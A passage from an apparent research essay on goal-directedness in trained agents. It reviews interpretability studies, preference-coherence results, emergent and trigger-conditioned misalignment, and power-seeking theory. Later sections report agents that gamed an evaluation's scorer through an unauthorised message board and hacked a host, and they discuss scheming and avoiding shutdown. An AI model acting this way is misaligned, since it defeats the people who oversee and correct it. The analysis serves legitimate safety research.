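Policy B also shows why finding the channels was not enough, since any agent that reacts to cheese has to register where it is, whether it plans a route to the cheese or merely turns towards it. Another experiment suggests that the channels have more to do with detecting cheese than with how strongly it attracts the agent. Mini and colleagues recorded how the presence of cheese in a maze changed the agent's activations, then subtracted that change while the agent moved. The agent became much less likely to head for the cheese, and usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Doubling the change, which might have been expected to strengthen the attraction, had no effect.

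They made a similar edit for the corner by comparing each maze with a version whose open path reached further up. Adding this difference drew the agent towards the top right, and they could combine it with the cheese subtraction without either edit interfering with the other. This is some evidence that the two attractions are separate, as shard theory proposes.

The study doesn't show how the network turns a location into a route. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. A network could find it by searching or by a simpler procedure, such as ruling out dead ends.

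### Plans in a puzzle game

Sokoban is a better test of planning because the player can push boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on it without giving them a planner or a model of the game. Their best-known network has three memory layers and runs through them three times before each move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 per cent of new levels.

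Guez and colleagues used only the agent's behaviour to judge whether it planned. They reasoned that a planner should cope with unfamiliar layouts, learn from little data, and do better when it has more time to think. The agent had trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. When it was forced to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, its success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5 per cent. They also asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. Their behavioural definition would include such a network, and it would include policy C's stored copy too.

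But behaviour is hard to interpret here. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trained a similar agent and found that the benefit of eight extra thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. The benefit then grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. The agent may have replaced planning with habits on the medium levels, as rats can after long training, or it may still have planned but already solved so many of those levels that extra time could help little.

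Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans themselves. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square of the board, the network holds 32 numbers per layer, written here as a vector g. The probe learns a vector w_k for each possible answer k, and picks the answer with the highest score

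$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g$$

One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, or that it never would. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Both did far better when trained on the network's activations than on the raw board.

Together, the answers for all the squares trace out a route for the agent and for each box. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and the network drops some that turn out to be blocked. When the experimenters made the agent wait five steps, the decoded routes predicted what it later did more accurately.

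A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Policy A could have a layer that records the coin's position perfectly, where a probe could read it, but the agent would still step right every time because no later layer uses it.

Bush and colleagues therefore changed the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. In some levels the agent walked the route itself, and in others it pushed a box along it. The table gives the percentage of 200 levels that the agent then solved by the long route, and the percentage when random vectors of similar length were added instead.

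| Layer changed | Walking: plan vectors | Walking: random vectors | Pushing: plan vectors | Pushing: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors sometimes worked too, so disturbing the network can be enough to push the agent off the short route. But the plan vectors worked much more often, which is strong evidence that the decoded plans help cause the agent's actions. The agent still solved these levels, so the change affected its route but not its ability to solve them. The plans appeared at about the same point in training as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time.

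The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists of examples of a better route replacing a worse one. The experimenters could make the agent take a detour, but they didn't change what its plans were for, and the boxes still ended up on the targets. Researchers can edit a target in the maze network without knowing the procedure that uses it, whereas they can see much of the procedure in the Sokoban network but haven't found a part they could edit to make the agent plan to put the boxes somewhere else.

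### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, normally combines a neural network with a search procedure written by programmers, as KataGo does. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network has 109 million weights and processes each position only once, but plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

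The experimenters asked whether the network considers its own next move before choosing its current one. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board that altered the network's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network, so it was unlikely to matter to simple heuristics. They then copied one square's activations from the network's run on the changed board into its run on the original board. Copying the activations for the destination of the later move, such as h4, had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce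 a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most influential of the 61 uninvolved squares lowered them by only 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

The experimenters also cut connections in the network's attention heads, which pass information between squares. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the destination of the later move to that of the first. Cutting this link lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, while cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect. Other heads pass information between squares according to how a particular piece moves. When the later move was a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from passing on information from the square where the rook would land. Interventions of this kind lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles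 that continued beyond the later move.

A probe also predicted the later move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for probes on an untrained copy of the network. But the evidence that information about the later move affects the present choice comes from the interventions.

Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network always looks ahead. They tested it on 22,500 puzzles, chosen from 900,000 because their network solved them and the weaker one didn't. Many of these puzzles involve sacrifices. The effects were smaller when the opponent's reply wasn't to the square the first piece had just moved to. The experiments followed a single line of play, so they can't show whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information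 about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead depends heavily on the position, as the mixture claim predicts for a network that plans in some situations and relies on quick judgement in others.

The chess network is weaker evidence than the Sokoban agent that reward alone can produce planning. Nobody built look-ahead into the network, but it learned by imitating the results of look-ahead searches that an earlier version of the program had carried out.

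### Arithmetic from partial rules

Other networks are accurate without using anything like a single general procedure. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models answer short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". The models combine many partial rules, which Nikankin and colleagues call a "bag of heuristics", rather than using one method that works for every subtraction, as a child can learn to do.

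Most of the paper's results come from Meta's Llama3-8B model. In each of its later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent of the layer, are enough to produce most of the correct answers. Each tends to respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the answers in that range more likely. The experimenters could assign 91 per cent of the important neurons to recognisable types of rule.

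A simplified example shows how such rules can produce an exact answer. For 226 − 68, a rule for the range 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. A rule that an even number minus an even number is even leaves 16. A rule about last digits leaves 158, 168 and 178, and a second range rule, for 140 to 165, leaves only 158, the correct answer. In the real model, each rule makes some answers more likely without eliminating the others, and the correct answer is the one that the rules combined make most likely.

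Nikankin and colleagues tested this explanation by switching neurons off. Accuracy was about 95 per cent beforehand. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points, with a larger drop on sums the rule applied to than on others. They also tested Pythia-6.9B, which has published copies from throughout its training. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced its accuracy almost to zero at every stage they examined. The rules accumulated gradually, and the researchers found no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

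This doesn't count against the models having goals. A shopkeeper who has memorised that seven eights are fifty-six still wants to be paid, and an agent can use rules of thumb to predict the outcomes of its actions, then choose among the actions based on those outcomes. We also can't learn much from sums about whether a model has goals, because they give it no outcome to pursue and no changed circumstances to adjust to.

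The finding weakens the argument that training will discover general procedures because they are shorter. Column subtraction is short and always works, but training produced thousands of specialised neurons that sometimes give the wrong answer. This result may not generalise far, because the models had to answer immediately, without working anything out in writing. They also read a number such as 226 as a single unit, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that read one digit at a time might learn a different method. The Sokoban agent, by contrast, had to solve levels it had never seen and could build up a plan over many rounds of computation, which may have made a general procedure more useful.

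When the models got a sum wrong, relevant rules still applied but gave the right answer slightly too little support. An agent that relied on such rules to predict consequences could fail much as KataGo does.

### A language model's map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, applied probes to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model with public weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model acted as an agent in grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. It received each grid as text, with symbols for walls, open cells, the goal and its own position, and chose one step at a time.

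The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating the grid or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. In another version, it reliably fetched a key to open a door blocking its way. When the experimenters removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. The keys-and-chests agent also collected keys it didn't need, but its attraction to them came from rewards in that same game.

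To find out what the model represented, the experimenters took activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason, and trained probes to predict what was in each cell. A small neural network probe was right about 70 per cent of the time overall. On 11-by-11 grids it was right 75.7 per cent of the time, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The decoded map was coarse. It usually marked the right cell as the goal, but often marked several neighbouring cells as well, and it showed many of the walls wrongly. The single most likely cell for the goal or the agent was, on average, less than two cells from the true one, even on the largest grids.

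After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while the accuracy with which another probe predicted the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. Longer plans were hard to decode both before and after reasoning. Before reasoning, the probe correctly predicted the next five moves in 7.3 per cent of cases, whereas guessing would be expected to succeed in only 0.1 per cent. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the general layout towards the immediate choice.

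Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the agent's mistakes were optimal moves on the map decoded from it. On average, 82.5 per cent of all its moves were optimal on the decoded map, as were 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. However, the moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map. When a move was wrong on the decoded map, it was right on the real grid in 61 to 87 per cent of cases, depending on the size of the grid. If the agent steered by this map, the map should predict its moves better than the real grid does. They got a better fit by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this makes any move more likely to count as optimal.

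They tried to settle the matter by copying activations between the model's runs on paired 7-by-7 grids. The grids in each pair differed only in the position of the agent or the goal, and no move was optimal on both. Copying one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the places where the probes had decoded the map. Copying every layer at once did change it, but only at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. That is close to replacing the input grid or the answer already computed, so it reveals little about what happens in between.

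Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information is spread over many layers, so changing one layer isn't enough. Alternatively, the map at the end of the prompt may be a by-product that the model hardly uses, because the text of the grid is still available while it reasons. To show that the agent uses the decoded map to navigate, experimenters would have to move the goal on that map and see the agent head for the new location, as the maze agent often did when Mini and colleagues edited channel 55.

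## Whether coherence grows with capability and reasoning

The maze and puzzle experiments provide little evidence about whether agents become more coherent as they become more capable. Language models are better suited to this question because they come in many sizes. Two studies of them seem to disagree. One found that larger models' preferences fit a single ranking better. The other found that models' mistakes become less consistent the longer they work on a task, and that making models larger doesn't reliably change this.

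### Ranking 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, or an asteroid hitting the Earth. Each question asked which of two outcomes the model would prefer, and the model could answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the outcomes, because a model with no clear preference often picks the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split between the two outcomes.

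There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, too many to ask about, so an algorithm chose the most informative ones. Mazeika and colleagues then assumed that each outcome x has a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ_x with variance σ_x². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \quad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

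Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d is the gap between the two means, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. Brown and Young's scores for maze agents work in much the same way.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also had more definite preferences and fewer cyclic preferences like those of the agent that traded drinks. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent.

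The preferences of more capable models also came closer to expected utility theory. Their utility for a gamble, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100, was closer to the average utility of its possible results. In 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings, more capable models valued each starting situation more closely in line with the endings it was likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the experimenters made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by having hard work reduce the chance of a promotion.

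One result from Mazeika and colleagues suggests that coherence does not always grow with capability. When they offered models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum later, the answers of more capable models fitted a hyperbolic discount curve better. On such a curve, a sum A that arrives in n months is worth A/(1 + kn) now. If k is 0.1, the model values $1,000 in 12 months at $455 and $1,300 in 18 months at $464, so it prefers to wait for the larger sum. If it applies the same curve a year later, it values the $1,300, now six months away, at $813, so it prefers to take the $1,000 immediately. An agent with one stable ranking of outcomes would not reverse its choice like this. Mazeika and colleagues emphasise a different feature of hyperbolic discounting, which is that it gives considerable weight to the distant future.

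### Wording and action

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to the questions affected the answers. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long passages about software. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, utilities stayed highly correlated across these versions.

Making the consequences more explicit had a larger effect. The original questions asked, for example, whether the model would prefer that people in one country or people in another were saved from a terminal illness. A critic reran part of the study and added to each option that the other group would die. With the original wording, GPT-4o's answers implied that one Japanese life was worth about 6.2 American lives. With the new wording, the figure was 1.7. The number of Christian lives worth one atheist life fell from 5.9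 to 1.4. The order of the countries and religions did not change.

The critic suggested that models treat the original question as asking which piece of news is better. News that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is good, because malaria is common there. The same news about someone in the United States might be worrying, because it suggests an outbreak. A person could prefer the first piece of news while valuing both lives equally. A co-author of the study replied that the questions were meant to be about news, and agreed that the models don't have a single utility function. He added that the exchange rates moved much closer to one to one when models could reason before answering.

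Models seem to have a fairly stable order of preference, but the strength of their preferences depends on the wording and on how much they think. A contextual utility function describes this better than a fixed one.

It is also unclear whether models act on these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The critic objected that the study tests only what models say they would do. The author answered that what a language model says is effectively what it does. The critic replied that no painting was in danger and that a model can presumably tell a questionnaire from an emergency. Treating words as actions is reasonable for a chatbot, but less so for an agent with tools. In the Blocksworld study,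 Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure its blocks again, but started building without doing so.

The same caution applies to a finding about changes to models' own values. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models disliked these futures more when the reversed preference was a strong one. An agent that acted on this dislike would try to protect its goals, but Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show that current models actively resist changes.

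### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and compared their failures. They reasoned that a model pursuing a wrong goal should keep producing the same wrong result, whereas a confused model should produce different ones. They split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

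Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 if the model always gives the same wrong answer.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. We write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0s for the others, and define its error as the sum of the squared differences from the correct answer. A right answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of 2. If a model answers A four times in ten and each of the others twice, its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The squared bias is the error of this average answer, 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. The model's average error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the remaining 0.72 is variance.

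| Answers in ten attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A four times, B six times | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| A nine times, B once | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The main multiple-choice results use a logarithmic version of this split, but Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern with the version in the table.

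For programming tasks, they scored each unit test as passed or failed. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence on that test is p. Over many equally weighted tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the model tried again.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. On every task, the models' errors were less consistent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked a particular question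 about being disconnected.

Harder questions could explain this, since models think about them for longer. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be partly a result of confusion rather than a cause of it.

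The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

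Averaging several answers also makes errors more consistent. An average of ten independent answers has a tenth of the variance of a single answer, but the same bias. An agent acting in the world can rarely use averaging, because it often can't undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for cases in which developers train a system towards a badly chosen goal. They expect consistent failures to dominate in those cases as systems improve, so they consider research on badly chosen goals relatively more important.

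### Does error-incoherence measure incoherence?

In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, the forum user RobertM objects that error-incoherence concerns only how a model's errors divide between bias and variance, which has little to do with whether the model pursues goals. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent by this measure. A very capable model with almost no bias and slightly more variance counts as extremely incoherent, but it could still be dangerous.

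The last row of the table shows the problem. Suppose the task is to tidy a server, answer A is doing so, and answer B is secretly copying the model to another machine. A model that does B once in ten attempts scores 0.9, although all its failures have the same result. One of the study's authors replied that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome that people don't want. That is true of a model that schemes whenever it gets the task, but not of one that schemes only occasionally or only when it doesn't think it is being tested.

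Another problem is that bias can come from a lack of ability rather than a different goal, as when a small network misses the bottom of the bowl. Variance can also be deliberate. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and one commenter pointed out that the measure would treat such behaviour as noise. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the variance term combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

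The result on longer reasoning may have another explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that on many questions a long argument can make several options look right, while a short one can do so for only one or two. Errors would then vary more after longer reasoning because of the questions, regardless of the model. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

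RobertM also thinks the study emphasises the wrong results on model size. As Google's Gemma 3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent in four of five groups of questions and slightly less consistent in the hardest group. Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. One of them replied to the criticism that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured, and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence.

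These criticisms weaken the inference that capable agents are unlikely to pursue a wrong goal, but they don't change the basic observation that models failed less predictably on longer tasks.

### Why both studies can be right

*Utility Engineering* tests whether a model's typical choices between different pairs of outcomes fit a single ranking. *The Hot Mess of AI* tests whether a model makes the same mistake when it repeats a task. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

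Suppose a model prefers x to y 70 per cent of the time, and y to z 70 per cent of the time. If the variances are equal, the utility formula predicts that it will prefer x to z 85 per cent of the time. If it does, the utilities fit perfectly, and a single ranking predicts its usual choice for every pair. But if we ask each question only once, the three answers form a cycle about 15 per cent of the time. If we treat x as the right answer to the choice between x and y, the model's error-incoherence on that question is 0.7.

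The largest models in *Utility Engineering* were more consistent than this example, with a low rate of cycles. This isn't surprising, because choosing a letter without reasoning is about the shortest task a model can have. Hägele and colleagues also found that errors on easy questions became more consistent as models grew. Both studies are compatible with a model that ranks outcomes in an orderly way but often acts inconsistently when it has to achieve one over hundreds of steps.

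The argument that capable agents will end up with coherent goals draws on money pumps and expected utility, which concern how well an agent's preferences fit together. That fit did improve with model size. But pursuing a goal over a long period also requires the agent to keep acting on the same preferences, and the evidence that larger models do this better is much weaker. Developers are working hard to make models more consistent over long tasks, since an agent that loses track is less useful. If they succeed, the models that Hägele and colleagues tested in 2025 may be a poor guide to later ones.

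### Broad dispositions and narrow triggers

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026) examines how widely a tendency learned in one setting spreads to others, which neither of the two studies above does. Betley and colleagues trained models, including GPT-4o, on examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. The retrained models often behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, giving malicious advice, acting deceptively and saying that AI should enslave humans.

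The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone can't explain it. The models seem to have learned something about the assistant's intentions. This looks like a broad disposition and resembles Ngo's idea that a simple, general value can replace many specific ones. But the retrained models still behaved well some of the time. When Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only after a certain trigger, the wider misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger.

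Developers can easily create such a condition by accident. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues studied three ways of preventing or reducing emergent misalignment: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, retraining the model afterwards on examples of good behaviour, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the bad behaviour so that the model doesn't learn to produce it unasked. All three could appear to work in standard tests, but when the prompt contained certain cues, the models showed the same broad misalignment as untreated models. The experiments with inoculation prompting also showed that these cues can be hard to predict.

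Ordinary testing can miss a problem of this kind. Suppose one conversation in a thousand contains a certain cue, and a model misbehaves in 40 per cent of those conversations and in no others. A test of 1,000 random conversations would have a 67 per cent chance of finding no misbehaviour.

Shard theorists would expect a learned tendency to depend on context in this way. Yet once a cue is present, the misbehaviour covers many unrelated subjects, which separate rules for each subject would not easily explain. The model more closely resembles the agent that fetched coins in red rooms and keys in blue ones, because the context selected a target that the agent then pursued throughout the room. The comparison is incomplete because a model that gives harmful answers on many subjects has a broad disposition, but it has a goal only if it also adjusts its actions to bring about some outcome.

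### A shared aim over several days

In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents coordinated over several days through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt says there were about 1,200 of them and describes a sustained effort to get the evaluation's scoring system to accept results they hadn't earned.

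The incident shows that current agents can keep up an unintended aim over a long task, at least as a group. Many separate agents worked towards the same wrong result, unlike an operator who gets distracted by poetry. This is less surprising on Hägele and colleagues' account than it may seem, because they expected consistent failures where training rewards the wrong thing, and training that rewards high scores could well encourage agents to cheat. The message board may also have helped keep the agents consistent. Variance builds up over a long task unless something corrects it, and agents that read each other's notes can return to a shared plan after one of them goes astray. Because the agents could influence each other in this way, their agreement doesn't amount to 1,200 independent pieces of evidence.

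The incident doesn't show that any of the agents had a lasting goal. The evaluation gave them a reason to seek a high score throughout, and the messages kept reminding them of what the others were trying to do. Under those conditions, habits for getting past graders could produce the same persistence. To tell the difference, experimenters could adapt the test that Adams and Dickinson gave their rats, telling agents partway through a task that the score no longer counts and seeing whether they stop trying to raise it. They could also move the agents to an unrelated task, without the message board, and see whether they give up some success there to serve the old aim.

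## What degrees of goal-directedness change about misgeneralization risk

Safety researchers usually worry more about goal misgeneralization than about capability misgeneralization. In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the loss of skills "benign" and the skilful pursuit of a wrong goal "malign" (cited in Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*).

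Trained agents often fail differently in different situations, whereas this division suits an agent that fails the same way everywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested mouse agents in 122 mazes with the same walls and starting point but different cheese positions. Some agents collected the cheese in some positions but not in others.

The two failures can also share a cause. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose their own targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. It argues that better estimates reduce both failures, because judging a target takes skill, and an agent that judges well rejects more of the bad targets it proposes.

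### A rare failure and a clumsy one

An example with invented numbers shows what the division leaves out. A selective agent pursues a proxy in 1 per cent of situations and succeeds in 90 per cent of those. A clumsy agent pursues the proxy in 30 per cent of situations and succeeds in 20 per cent of those.

| | Selective agent | Clumsy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all situations in which it competently does the wrong thing | 0.9% | 6% |
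| Chance that 100 random tests never show this | 40% | 0.2% |
| Random tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | 332 | 49 |

If every success at the wrong thing does equal harm, the clumsy agent is almost seven times as harmful. But suppose a developer runs 100 random tests and withholds any agent that competently does the wrong thing even once. The selective agent passes 40 per cent of the time, so its expected rate of harm after testing is 0.4 × 0.9 per cent, or about 0.36 per cent. The clumsy agent's rate is about 0.012 per cent, 30 times lower. The developer could also detect the clumsy agent from its failed attempts at the wrong thing, which would occur in 24 per cent of situations.

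A proxy that is active only in some contexts can therefore do less harm on average and still be more dangerous to a developer who relies on random tests. An overall goal-directedness score would obscure this danger, because an agent that pursues the proxy only in those contexts would score low.

Improving an agent's skills can also increase the risk. If further training raised the clumsy agent's success rate to 90 per cent without changing when it pursues the proxy, it would competently do the wrong thing in 27 per cent of situations instead of 6. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give this warning in general terms and credit it to Ngo and colleagues.

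### How much goal-directedness power-seeking needs

The most serious warnings about misgeneralization concern agents that seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A switched-off agent can achieve almost nothing, so agents with very different goals have a reason to avoid shutdown. The paper proves that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open in this way. It makes no claim about when real systems might seek power, and real systems are rarely optimal.

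*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that a range of decision-making procedures tend to seek power, including some that are far from optimal. It is enough that changing a procedure's parameters can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If one option leaves many outcomes open and another leaves few, more parameter settings will lead to the first. However, the result is about most settings, so it doesn't establish that a particular trained agent, which has only one setting, will choose that option.

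Krakovna and Kramar try to close this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They define the training-compatible goal set as every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the corridor with the coin always at the right end, this set includes reaching the coin, reaching the right end, and countless goals that differ only in situations the agent did not meet in training.

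Suppose such an agent, in a new situation, can either shut down or go to one of three rooms and stay there. Its goal gives 5 points for shutting down, which it can collect only once, and 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 points per step in the three rooms. If each step counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, staying in the best room forever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3 points, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the 5 points with the points for any room, staying in that room forever is worth 50 points, so the agent avoids shutdown. All three swapped goals fit the training data as well as the original, because the agent never visited these states in training.

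For every compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least three favour avoiding it. With n places to stay, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, so with nine places the share is at least 90 per cent.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result. The agent must have learned a goal, and training must have picked that goal at random from the compatible set. The agent must also give enough weight to later steps, and no state it saw in training can be reachable from the new situation. In terms of the profile of goal-directedness, these assumptions give the agent breadth and a long horizon from the start. Policy A, which always steps right, has neither, and would keep stepping right whether or not an off switch was in its way. The assumption of random choice is also doubtful, since training favours some compatible goals over others. The proof shows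 that an agent that already has a broad, far-sighted goal is likely to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't establish whether training produces such agents.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but that it may not help much in predicting what particular agents will do. The paper says the idea should be more predictive when agents have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

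Carlsmith thinks that messily goal-directed agents can also seek power, as people do. In an earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he considers the objection that people seek power only because evolution selected for it. He answers that the argument about AI systems rests on the usefulness of power, not on a comparison with people. He gives more weight to the possibility that developers who actively try could train AI systems not to seek power in unintended ways, an effort that had no counterpart in human evolution.

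Scheming, in which an agent behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, may require more goal-directedness. Carlsmith imagines an assistant trained to handle short requests helpfully and honestly, which could earn much of its reward through local habits and tastes. To be a schemer, it would also need to keep calculating whether good behaviour still served its long-term aim, and be ready to drop those habits once it didn't. Similarly, he argues that AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, adapts flexibly within the game but would have to be much more goal-directed to play well only as a step towards power. Carlsmith thinks confusion about goal-directedness is one of the most likely ways the whole discussion of AI alignment could be misguided.

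An agent could also seek power out of habit. If gaining resources and keeping options open helped with many training tasks, reward would strengthen those behaviours directly, and the agent might continue them without reasoning about what the power was for. This requires little more than skill at a broad range of tasks. The agent might not have learned to hide these habits from supervisors, though, so testers should find them easier to notice than a deliberate scheme to gain power.

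### Can an intended value survive among others?

If trained agents are bundles of values, developers may not need to instil a single perfect goal. It might be enough for the intended value to be strong among several. Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes how this could work, using diamonds as a stand-in for human values, which are harder to specify. The story ends with the AI system killing everyone and making huge numbers of diamonds, which Turner counts as a success for the purposes of the exercise.

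The system first learns the concept of a diamond from large amounts of data and from imitating people who walk towards diamonds. The trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other objects put in their place, so that it doesn't learn to approach anything shiny. They do this early, before the system has learned enough about its training to fake the right response. Later it plays chess and solves mazes, with a diamond at the end of each task. The trainers also offer it a choice between two certain diamonds and a 50 per cent chance of five, and reward it for choosing the gamble, which yields 2.5 diamonds on average.

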